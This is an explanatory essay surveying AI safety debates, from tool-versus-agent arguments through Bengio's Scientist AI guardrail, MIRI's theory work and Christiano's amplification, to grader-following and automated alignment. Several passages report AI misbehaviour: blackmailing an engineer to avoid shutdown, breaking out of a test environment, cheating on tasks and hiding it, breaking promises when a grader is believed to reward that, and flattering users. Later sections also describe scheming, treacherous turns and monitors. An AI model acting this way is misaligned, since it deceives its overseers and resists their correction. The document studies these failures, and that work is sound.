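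A computer scientist who disagreed with Gwern thought that most of the intelligence in AI would come from very large models that learn to predict fixed data, with agency as a fairly thin layer on top. That described the early language models well. Since then, companies have added a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and gets rewards for success. Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* (2025) credits this approach with breaking records in programming and science. On one test of real software problems, the best score rose from 2% to about 72% during 2024. Larger models and better supporting software probably account for some of the rise, but the rise still favours Gwern's view that learning by acting also makes systems better at thinking.

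### Karnofsky's later view

Karnofsky changed his mind about much of this. In 2016 he wrote that he had once assumed AI experts had good reasons for being unconcerned and hadn't bothered to explain them. He had thought the difference between tools and agents was a likely reason. After getting to know people in the field, he no longer believed a good reason existed. Open Philanthropy, the foundation he helped run, made AI risk one of its main causes and became a major funder of MIRI, the institute he had declined to recommend. By 2022 he was writing that training by trial and error could give AI systems aims nobody intended. He joined Anthropic in 2025.

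He ended up much closer to Yudkowsky on the size of the danger than on what to do about it. His later work has mostly concerned safety standards for companies that build AI by trial and error, a very different approach from proving that a design is friendly before switching it on.

### Many services instead of one mind

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed a different limit in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler thought people imagined superintelligence as a single agent because they were picturing a mind. He argued that AI research instead produces services, such as translating a document or designing a chip. Each service does a bounded task with limited time and resources, and then stops.

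Some services would help develop others, so AI could speed up its own development without any single system rewriting itself. The collection as a whole would have general intelligence and could produce a new service for each new task. Someone planning a factory might get competing designs from several services, have other services criticise them, choose one, and assign the construction as separate tasks. So Drexler's services may act, unlike Karnofsky's tools. People keep control by choosing the plan, limiting each task, and using independent systems that could not easily collude.

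One objection is that a collection of AI services can behave like an agent even if no single service does. For example, a company can pursue profit for decades although most of its employees have narrow jobs. Another objection is that some work, such as running a company, needs long plans and constant adjustment, so it is hard to divide into bounded tasks. Separate services may also perform worse than one general system, because skills learned in one field carry over to others. Language models have mostly confirmed this objection, since a single model now translates, writes code and gives medical advice.

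That counts against Drexler's forecast more than his safety proposal, because people can still run many copies of a general model, each with a small job and no memory of the others. But the copies are less independent than Drexler wanted, and a critic that is a copy of the planner will tend to miss what the planner missed.

Drexler accepted that dangerous agents might emerge easily in a world full of AI services. *LLMs as a planning overhang* (2024) treats this as a reason to worry about useful tools, because the first real agents could gain a lot of planning ability from them at once. It considers speeding up agents and slowing down tools, so that agents arrive while they are still weak. This reverses the usual advice and makes sense only to someone who is sure that agents are coming regardless.

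### Scientist AI

Karnofsky and Drexler mainly proposed limits on how people use an AI system once they have it, while Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped invent deep learning, wants to change how people train it. A chatbot that only prints text is a tool by Karnofsky's definition, but it has learned from human writing, which is full of human motives, and then from rewards for pleasing people. Bengio thinks either kind of training can give it goals that nobody chose.

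Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model looks at observations and generates theories to explain them, in terms of causes and effects. An inference machine then answers questions by estimating probabilities, averaging over the theories:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(T | X) × P(Y | X, T)

Here X is the question and its context, Y is a possible answer, and T is a theory. The sum runs over all theories, and each probability is also conditional on the observations.

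Suppose two theories explain the cracks in a bridge. One has a probability of 70% and implies a 1% chance of collapse this year. The other has a probability of 30% and implies a 20% chance. The overall chance of collapse is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 6.7%. A system that used only the more likely theory would answer 1%, and somebody might leave the bridge open. The designers want these probabilities to be calibrated, so that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. In practice, a neural network has to approximate the sum because there are too many theories to list.

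The system also has to separate what people say from what is true. If a web page states that a drug is safe, the system would treat this only as evidence that somebody wrote it. The author may have written it because the drug is safe, or because they had a financial interest in saying so. An ordinary language model learns to predict what people would write next, whereas this system would estimate which explanation is right. Robert Wiblin, summarising a 2026 interview with Bengio, compares the system to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather.

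Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency needs intelligence, means of acting, and goals. Their design keeps the intelligence, restricts the means of acting to reporting probabilities, and tries to remove the goals. The system learns from a fixed set of data, so nothing it does in the world can earn a reward, and it keeps no memory between questions. Each question should also have only one correct answer, so the system cannot choose an answer for its effects.

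Self-fulfilling predictions threaten that last condition. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and make it fail. If it predicts that the bank will survive, that may also come true. Since both predictions could be accurate, whatever determines which one the system gives also influences what happens to the bank. The 2025 proposal was to ask the system what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. Such a prediction can't fulfil itself, but it may be wrong once somebody publishes it.

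A theory inside the world model might contain a hidden agent with its own plans. Bengio and colleagues think this is unlikely because longer theories start with lower probabilities. Each extra bit of description halves the probability, so 10 bits of hidden instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less likely. This argument works only if the agent makes the theory longer. The data come from a world where people scheme, so a good theory already needs a description of scheming, and a hidden agent might reuse that description and add little length.

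The system could help human scientists, but its most immediate use would be as a guardrail for AI agents. An agent proposes an action, the guardrail estimates the probability of harm, and the action goes ahead only if the estimate is below a set limit. For the short term, Bengio and colleagues planned to make the guardrail by fine-tuning an existing language model. That is quicker than training one from scratch, but the guardrail would start out with that model's tendencies.

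### What LawZero has produced

Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. It began with about $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. By January 2026, Bengio said he was confident of a technical solution, though he had felt desperate about AI three years earlier (Infobae, *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución*, 2026).

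LawZero's main argument for that confidence appeared in the summer. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of some specified harm too far even with a guardrail checking its answers. The bound is

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

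Untrained, randomly initialised predictors can be grouped by their approximate score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most 0.1%.

The case for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. The predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 people, or 10,000 replies in all, for the chatbot to seriously harm them. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10 to the power of −20,000.

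But the errors of a neural network are rarely independent. A predictor that underrates slow emotional manipulation would probably do so for every user, and that one flaw could produce all 10,000 errors. If 1% of predictors had it, R would be about 1%. Bengio and colleagues say the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, though, the theorem gives little reason to expect a small number.

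The case for a small C is that training never rewards a predictor for what its answers cause, so nothing pushes it towards dangerous answers. This argument is the most original part of the proposal, and it rules out an obvious way for bad goals to arise. But a feature that improves prediction could still happen to make a predictor dangerous. Nobody can compute C or R directly. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar scores, but failing to find any wouldn't prove the claim.

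A guardrail that checks each answer separately can also miss the answers' combined effect. If each of 500 answers raises the odds of a disaster by 1%, and the effects multiply, the odds become about 145 times as high. The safety case therefore needs a further assumption about the whole run of answers. The safety case also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes from poor data, or the safety of any agent that people build around the predictor.

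The paper contains no experiments. It lists requirements for the software that would turn raw text into records of who said what, but gives no finished algorithm. A separate 2026 study, which shares some authors with the paper, found that existing language models can recognise noise applied to their internal activity, but it didn't test the new design. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components at scale.

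### Can a predictor guard an agent?

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises two objections to the guardrail. It uses ideas from cryptography to show that, for some AI systems, no filter with much less computing power than the system itself can block every harmful prompt. Bengio and colleagues already require a guardrail at least as capable as the agent, which partly answers this objection, but such a guardrail would need a lot of computing power. The paper also questions why anyone with such a capable and trustworthy system would run the untrusted agent at all.

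The answer is probably commercial, since companies already have agents and customers want the work done, not a list of probabilities. A machine guardrail also avoids the delay that Gwern described, because nobody has to wait for a person to read each proposal. Gwern's claim about intelligence is a more serious objection. If systems that learn by acting become better thinkers than those that learn only by predicting, the guardrail will fall behind the agents it is supposed to check.

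LawZero can't settle this with $30 million. At the launch, Bengio planned to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. By November 2026 he was also asking for more time. He told CBS News, in *We're racing towards huge dangers*, that companies, governments and AI lab employees should stop developing ever more capable systems.

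### What the spread of agents refutes

Companies now sell agents that write software and operate other programs for hours with little supervision. Karnofsky's expectation that advanced AI would be a tool by default was wrong, at least as a forecast of what people would build, and Gwern's forecast was much more accurate. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that the comforting prediction that society would reject autonomous agents until somebody could make them safe was also wrong.

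For a few years, though, Karnofsky seemed to be right on an important point, because chatbots could discuss almost any subject while doing very little on their own. This surprised people who had expected such general ability to require an agent. But programmers could easily turn a chatbot into an agent by sending its suggestions to a computer to carry out, returning the results and asking what to do next. Bengio and colleagues admit that someone could do the same with a Scientist AI. Keeping an AI as a tool therefore depends on everyone who has a copy choosing not to convert it, and probably on a law against doing so.

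None of this shows that a tool is as dangerous as an agent if people keep it as a tool. In *Aren't AIs just tools?* (2025), part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. They also cite Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on programming tasks and, according to users, sometimes hid the cheating. They conclude that training AI for harder tasks makes it more like an agent, whether or not its makers want that. But both systems had been through reinforcement learning and were carrying out tasks on a computer, so the cases are weak evidence about a system that has done neither.

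Flattery is better evidence against Karnofsky, who saw no reason to expect a tool to mislead its user. Chatbots that only reply have told vulnerable users that their dangerous beliefs or plans were sound, because training rewarded answers that people liked. Taking away an AI's power to act is therefore not enough to make its advice honest. Bengio claims that a different kind of training would be enough, but this can't be tested on the agents now on sale, because nobody trained them that way.

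## Theory before building, or learning by building

Bengio's safety case is a theorem about a kind of AI that nobody has yet trained at scale. Most AI companies instead build a system and then correct what goes wrong. Safety researchers have argued since at least 2010 about whether theory or building should come first. Some thought people needed a theory of safe AI before building anything powerful, while others thought no useful theory would appear until people had built and studied weaker systems.

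### The "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel led OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI that the Singularity Institute had helped to fund in 2008. For a while he was also the institute's research director, at least in title. By 2010, people influenced by the institute were writing on his blog that OpenCog would kill everyone if it succeeded. He replied in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* (2010), an essay that the think tank IEET also published.

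The Scary Idea was that anyone who builds advanced AI without a proof of its friendliness, or something close to a proof, will very probably end the human race. Goertzel couldn't find the argument for this written down anywhere, so he reconstructed it from four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may soon drift to values that leave no place for people.
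- Once AI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely. The AI then improves itself so fast that nobody can intervene.
- A hard takeoff that starts without proven friendliness will very probably produce an AI that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

He found the claim about random minds fairly plausible, but later called it irrelevant because nobody proposes to build a mind at random. He thought human values were robust, since they have changed many times and already take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after some system had very obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. He had no firm view on how a takeoff would end, which he thought would depend on features of the AI that people could identify only by experimenting.

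A person can reject the Scary Idea and still think AI is very dangerous. Someone who sees a 50% chance of a hard takeoff, and a 50% chance that it would then end in extinction, doesn't think extinction very probable but still puts it at 25%. Goertzel accepted that AI could wipe people out, but he worried more about malicious people misusing early systems. He also thought that holding back would do harm, because people die every day of diseases that advanced AI could help to cure.

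He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. A proof about a real machine depends on the laws of physics, which scientists sometimes revise, and on a precise definition of "safe", which nobody has. He suspected that any highly intelligent system running on a realistic amount of hardware would be partly unpredictable. His own design, GOLEM, might keep its goals while rewriting itself, but it needed far too much computing power to be built.

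He proposed to build artificial toddlers, laboratory assistants, video game characters and robot servants, and to study their ethics along with their thinking. Researchers would develop a theory from the experiments, and humanity could then decide whether to continue or pause. The plan works only if the early systems are too weak to take off and similar enough to later systems that people can learn something about the later ones by studying them.

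### The institute's answer

The institute's fullest answer came in a public debate, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). Goertzel complained that people at the institute stated the idea with great confidence but retreated when he pressed them. He recalled Salamon telling a class at Rutgers University that a superhuman AI built without a theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. By his account, she defended this with the argument about random minds, then fell back on the weaker claim that even a small risk of extinction calls for great care. He asked the institute to withdraw the idea, argue for it rigorously or admit that it was an intuition.

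Muehlhauser said the idea was a common view at the institute, but conceded that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He promised to write up whatever he still believed after trying to formalise it. The lack of such an argument doesn't show how large the risk is, and Goertzel acknowledged that he had no rigorous argument for his own intuition either.

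They also disagreed about whether a very capable AI would keep its goals. Muehlhauser thought, for Omohundro's reasons, that a machine whose goal was to turn every molecule into the shape of Mickey Mouse would never drop that goal. Goertzel objected that Omohundro's argument was about evolution and covered only AIs that compete with each other. That seems wrong, since a machine with no rivals can also make more Mickey Mouses with more material. Goertzel's better objection was that working everything out from explicit goals takes a lot of computing, so real minds may be driven partly by other processes and may drift away from very odd goals. One reader thought the institute was imagining a program that maximises something, while Goertzel was imagining something partly like a person.

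Goertzel (2015) reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in an essay of the same name. He granted that Bostrom had put the case more rigorously than the institute had. He didn't think the case was any stronger, though, arguing that Bostrom showed disaster was possible but wrote as if it were likely. Bostrom had warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong. Goertzel suggested looking for such turns in AIs less intelligent than people, to find out what conditions produce them. Researchers have since run experiments that come close to this.

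### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed a fallback, an AI about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. It would stop anyone from building technology that threatened its mission, help to end disease and scarcity, and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Its programming would strongly discourage it from changing its goals, rapidly raising its own intelligence, or doing anything that most people would oppose if they knew about it in advance.

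He reasoned that nobody can halt technology, that each advance lets fewer people do more damage with less money, and that human institutions are too slow to keep watch. He did not want to restrain technology permanently, so the nanny would only delay superintelligence. In a journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also considered a nanny that would prevent it forever. The plan depends mostly on a nanny being much easier to build than an AI that could safely take humanity all the way to superintelligence.

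Muehlhauser and Salamon disagreed; according to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, they expected a safe nanny to require solving most, if not all, of the problems of friendly AI. Goertzel answered that the hardest problem was keeping goals stable through radical self-modification, which the nanny would never attempt. He was probably right that this removes one problem, but the nanny would still have to judge what most people would oppose, and he conceded that it might misread even its instruction to listen to corrections. His plan also required the nanny to keep its goals for 200 years. When people asked why it would, he said that an AI built to pursue certain goals has no reason to change them, which is similar to Muehlhauser's point about the Mickey Mouse machine.

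Chalmers argued that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time somebody finishes one, somebody else will probably have a more intelligent AI without the restraints. A worldwide project with far more resources than any rival might avoid this. But Chalmers doubted that countries could coordinate so well, and feared that one breakaway project could leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried.

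### Trusting a successor that reasons as you do

The institute became MIRI in 2013 and spent the next few years mainly on mathematics. Its researchers didn't expect to write out a proof that a finished AI was friendly. They wanted to understand, in simplified settings, questions that nobody could yet state precisely, such as how a mind should decide whether to trust a cleverer mind that it is about to create. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described one obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). In outline:

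1. An AI acts only after proving that the action is safe. It uses a fixed set of axioms and rules, T.
2. It designs a cleverer successor that follows the same policy and also uses T.
3. It can't predict what the successor will do, so it can't check each action in advance. It does know that the successor will act only on a proof.
4. To approve the successor, it therefore has to prove, within T, that for every action, if T proves the action safe, then the action is safe.

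The last step looks harmless, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules it out. Write □P for "T proves P". Löb showed that

if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P

Let P be the statement that a particular action is safe. If the AI could complete step 4 for every action, then T would prove every action safe, including the fatal ones. A reliable T can't do that, so the AI can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

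An AI can approve a successor with weaker axioms. Suppose the original AI has 100 extra axioms, each stating that the system below it can be trusted. Its successor can have 99, the next one 98, and so on, until the hundredth successor has none left and can't approve another of the same kind. An AI meant to improve itself indefinitely would have to become a weaker reasoner, in this one respect, with each improvement.

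No real AI acts only on proofs, and people manage to trust their colleagues without proofs. MIRI replied that if nobody can describe trustworthy self-improvement even for an idealised reasoner, nobody knows what to look for in a real one. Its researchers made some progress by replacing proof with probability. *Logical Induction*, published in 2016 by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that gives probabilities to unproved mathematical statements as if it were running a betting market on them, and that comes to trust its own future estimates. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use. Goertzel had said in 2015 that MIRI's theorems were interesting but had no particular implications yet for the practical world.

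### Christiano's alternative

Paul Christiano worked with MIRI on a paper about probability and self-reference, but he came to prefer starting from existing machine learning, because researchers could test their ideas on it straight away. In *Prosaic AI Alignment* (2016) he argued that people might reach human-level AI by enlarging the neural networks they already had, without learning anything deep about how minds work. A theory of ideal reasoners might then have little to do with the machines people built.

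Its main weakness was supervision. A person can reward a model for good answers only if the person can tell which answers are good, and this gets harder as the model becomes more capable. Christiano's proposed solution, iterated amplification, goes like this:

1. Train a model to imitate a person who answers simple questions.
2. Give the person many copies of the model as assistants. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, passes them to the copies and combines the answers. The team is slow, but it can handle harder questions than the person or the model can alone.
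3. Train a new model to produce the team's answers directly, either by imitating them or by earning rewards from the team.
4. Give the person copies of the new model, and repeat.

The team is always more capable than the model it is training, so in principle it can judge that model's work. If the copies are trustworthy, the team should be too, and the next model will be too if training preserves this trustworthiness. Each step is small, but if every question splits into ten, then after six rounds the model's answer stands in for a million small pieces of work.

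Mistakes also add up. If one piece in 10,000 contains a serious error, a million pieces contain about 100. Asking three copies each time and taking the majority answer would cut the expected number to about 0.03, but only if the copies err independently, and copies of the same model usually don't.

In *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (2018), Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tried the scheme on five small algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. A simple program took the person's place. The models learned to solve the problems without seeing a correct answer to a hard one, and took only modestly longer to learn than models that had seen the answers. This showed that the loop can work when somebody already knows how to split up the problem. Nobody knew whether people could split up scientific research, or a judgement about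 somebody's motives, this way.

### Yudkowsky's objections

In 2018, Yudkowsky published a long critique, *Challenges to Christiano's Capability Amplification Proposal*. He thought the training steps assumed that most of the problem was already solved. Training can select a model that gives the same answers as the team on the examples it has seen, but it doesn't ensure that the model is doing only that. A model clever enough to imitate a person very well might have its own aims and imitate for as long as doing so served them.

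Yudkowsky also denied that a large system inherits good intentions from its parts. He used the philosopher John Searle's example of a person in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. He pointed out that if the room orders a meal, the person inside can't make it order what they like. Similarly, a million well-meaning assistants who each see a fragment might together carry out a plan that none of them understands or would approve of. He also doubted that short pieces of work by ordinary people could be combined into what a brilliant researcher does over years.

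Christiano agreed that training was a weak point. He wanted the team to search for inputs that make the new model misbehave, and to examine its internal workings as well as its answers. He replied to the Chinese room objection that the assistants needn't understand the whole plan as long as each one honestly tries to help whoever asked the question, which includes reporting anything suspicious. He thought this kind of helpfulness would tend to correct itself, because an AI that mostly wants to be helpful will help people find the ways in which it isn't. Yudkowsky instead expected a small defect to grow as the system became more capable, because he thought accepting correction tends to conflict with pursuing any goal.

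Neither of them could settle this by argument, because it depends on what training puts into a model, and the models available in 2018 were too simple to show that.

### How the programmes fared

In 2017 MIRI began a new set of projects, which it mostly kept secret. In December 2020 it announced that they had largely failed and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in them to keep them as its main focus. In January 2024 it wrote that it didn't expect technical research to solve alignment in time, and it turned to campaigning for a halt to advanced AI development. Its earlier mathematical research continued on a small scale but seems to have had almost no influence on the systems that companies train.

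MIRI's failure fits Goertzel's prediction that theory alone wouldn't get far, although OpenCog didn't lead to human-level AI either. MIRI instead concluded that the problem was harder than anyone had hoped, and that this was a reason to be more afraid of building AI without a solution.

Christiano's programme had much more practical success, mostly through its simplest component. In 2017 he, Jan Leike and colleagues showed that a simulated robot could learn a backflip from about 900 human choices between pairs of short video clips. Companies later used the same method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to turn language models into chatbots that follow instructions. Some critics think the method did more to make AI profitable than to make it safe. Christiano accepted that it had sped up commercial AI a little, but thought companies would soon have found something similar.

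Amplification itself has had a smaller role. OpenAI tried a related method in 2021, training a model to summarise passages of a book and then to summarise the summaries. The results matched human-written summaries for about 5% of books. Christiano left OpenAI the same year and founded the Alignment Research Center, where he returned to theory. He looked for a way to make a model's answers reflect the information it has learned, even when people would find a false answer more convincing. Although he had advocated working with existing systems, he didn't expect experiments alone to solve this problem. By November 2026 he too thought the risk of an AI takeover was high.

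### One chance or many

Yudkowsky's main argument, set out most fully in *AGI Ruin* (2022), is that engineers' usual method of learning from failure stops working once an AI is capable enough to kill everyone. The first time people run such a system, its goals have to be good enough, because if they aren't, nobody will be left to fix them. People can experiment on weaker systems, but he expects many of the fatal problems to appear only at the dangerous level. The treacherous turn is one example, since a system too weak to overpower its makers has no reason to try.

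Christiano replied within weeks, in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that people have to succeed on the first critical try, but thought they could learn useful things beforehand. Researchers could deliberately create small versions of the feared failures, such as a model that deceives its supervisors, and practise detecting and removing them. He thought the greater difficulty was institutional, because nothing forces a company to solve alignment before it builds a more powerful system, or shows it which small failures to worry about.

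So Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that there is one chance, but disagree about how much work on weaker systems helps prepare for it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a dangerous system could have 20 separate flaws, any of which would be fatal, and that developers fix every flaw that shows up in weaker systems. If each flaw independently has a 95% chance of showing up early, the chance that all of them do is only 36%. If each has a 99% chance, it is 82%. With just five possible flaws, each with a 95% chance, it is 77%. Yudkowsky in effect argues that there are many such flaws and that some have almost no chance of showing up early. Christiano would probably question the assumption that the flaws are independent, since methods that catch one kind of deception are likely to catch others.

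The choice also depends on how abruptly AI improves. Christiano has long expected AI to improve fairly continuously, so that the first dangerous system closely resembles one that people have already studied. Yudkowsky expects larger jumps, which would make earlier systems a poor guide. But gradual progress helps only if weak systems reveal their flaws, and a model that has learned to look good on tests might hide them at every stage.

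### What models learn from their graders

In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested for something close to this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They asked whether a model does what its developers want or whatever it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's work during reinforcement learning. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

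Stating the grader's wishes in a prompt is a poor test, because capable models often suspect a trick. The researchers instead trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what the grader and other parties preferred. They made two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader wanted some feature f and the developers wanted the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. If R is how often a copy's work has feature f, the measure is

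gap = R(grader wants f, developers don't) − R(developers want f, grader doesn't)

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports a check of the method on models that the researchers deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the developers. The method mostly identified which party a model was trained to please, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

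They then applied it to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run for capability alone, with no safety training. Later versions followed the grader more on harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, while their preferences among the other parties changed much less. The increase in following the grader was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

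Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then couldn't finish its task without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

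When the late version believed the grader wanted the task finished, it broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any of the documents, but it became honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty. Such a model could look honest in a real safety test just because it expected the test to reward honesty.

Training a model to cheat on its tasks also made it follow the grader more. In an open OpenAI model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat, the average gap on one coding habit rose from 33 to 86 points. In a second model, which had learned the cheating less thoroughly, the gap rose from 2 to 15.

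Yudkowsky's side can fairly claim that it predicted from theory that an AI's good behaviour could depend on who is judging, and that this failure then appeared without anyone intending it and grew with training. The failure also makes other experiments less informative. Goertzel and Christiano can claim that researchers found and measured it in a system too weak to be dangerous, as they had said experiments would allow. The o3 versions had no safety training, though, so the study doesn't show how much of this failure remains in models that companies release.

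### Teaching reasons instead of answers

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which AI models faced fictional dilemmas. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that models from many developers sometimes behaved very badly in these tests, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They describe how Anthropic tried to fix this and how well each remedy carried over to new situations. Most of the experiments used older models, whose main training predated the published scenarios.

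To reduce bad behaviour, researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas much like the tests, all showing an AI that behaves well. The average rate of bad behaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also explained its values as it made the right choice, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much material.

More surprisingly, three million tokens of conversations in which a user has the ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of the direct training (a token is a word or part of one). The advice-trained model also did better on a broader automated check for misbehaviour, where training on the dilemmas themselves had helped less. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution,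 Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate went back up to 19%.

In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, none of them written to resemble the tests. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

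This is the best evidence so far for learning by building. The researchers tried many datasets and found that advice to users worked better than examples of the right action, a result nobody had derived from theory. It also fits Goertzel's old idea that people would pass on values to an AI more by teaching it than by defining them. Some of the lessons carried over to situations quite unlike the training, which is evidence against the fear that training teaches only narrow habits.

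However, these measurements only cover behaviour on tests, and a model that follows its grader could improve on such tests by getting better at guessing what they reward. The trained models' explanations don't rule this out, because the training also taught them to give good explanations. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating, and they say aligning superintelligent AI remains unsolved. Running the promise test on a model before and after advice training would show whether its honesty still depended on the grader.

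Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, is less encouraging. It says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier study, which found that most of its methods worked much less well than the best ones, but it suggests that seven months later the company had no training method that reliably generalized.

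The same update is relevant to whether people can check a model's reasons directly. Fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, so the team is moving to work that could improve safety within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are more promising, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on them. Such monitoring can catch things that never appear in a model's output. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic monitor that found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

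For Christiano's side, this is the sort of tool that lets people learn from a model before it is dangerous. But Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a main defence, and if Yudkowsky is right, they would have to be reliable the first time a system is capable of defeating them.

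## Having AI systems do the safety research

Christiano's amplification scheme used copies of a model to judge the work of a slightly more capable one. A more ambitious plan would have the copies do the safety research themselves. They would look for ways to align their successor, the successor would do the same for the next system, and people would check the results for as long as they could. The plan appeals to people who expect advanced AI within a few years, because human enhancement and brain emulation seem too slow and a halt would require governments to agree.

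### How the plan works

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a critique from Britain's AI Security Institute, describe the plan before arguing against it. Roughly, it goes like this:

1. Developers train an agent that does alignment research about as well as a person, and satisfy themselves that it isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't covertly pursuing aims of its own.
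2. They run many copies. The copies write code, run experiments and look for ways to make a more capable agent safe, while people choose the directions and check the results.
3. People and agents combine the evidence into one estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming.
4. If the estimate is good enough, the developers deploy the next agent, which joins the workforce and helps to assess its own successor.
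5. The cycle repeats. People delegate more each time, and hand over the main responsibility once agents do all of the research better than they do.

If AI systems do the safety research, people themselves have to align only a system about as capable as a good researcher, not a superintelligence. Each generation of AI then aligns the next, which is a manageable problem if the next is only a little more capable. In 2022 Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, called that first system a minimal viable product for alignment, after the software industry's term for the simplest version worth releasing.

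### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. OpenAI gave the team four years to find out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. In AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike discussed the intermediate goal of building a trustworthy AI alignment researcher, about as capable as a human, that would do the rest of the work. The team also planned to train some misaligned models on purpose to test whether its methods detected them.

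Its first paper, which SiliconANGLE covered in *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models* (2023), studied whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. People supervising a superintelligence would be the weak side, so the researchers used a model of about GPT-2's ability in place of the people and GPT-4 in place of the superintelligence. The small model labelled training examples, often wrongly, and GPT-4 learned from the labels. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the two models GPT-4 recovered:

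recovered share = (S − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the weak model's score, C is the strong model's score after training on correct labels, and S is the strong model's score after training on the weak model's labels. If W is 60%, C is 90% and S is 80%, the strong model has recovered two-thirds of the gap between W and C. With the best method, GPT-4 outperformed its supervisor on language tasks, reaching roughly the level of GPT-3.5. It recovered much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to alignment.

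The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He went to Anthropic to continue the work.

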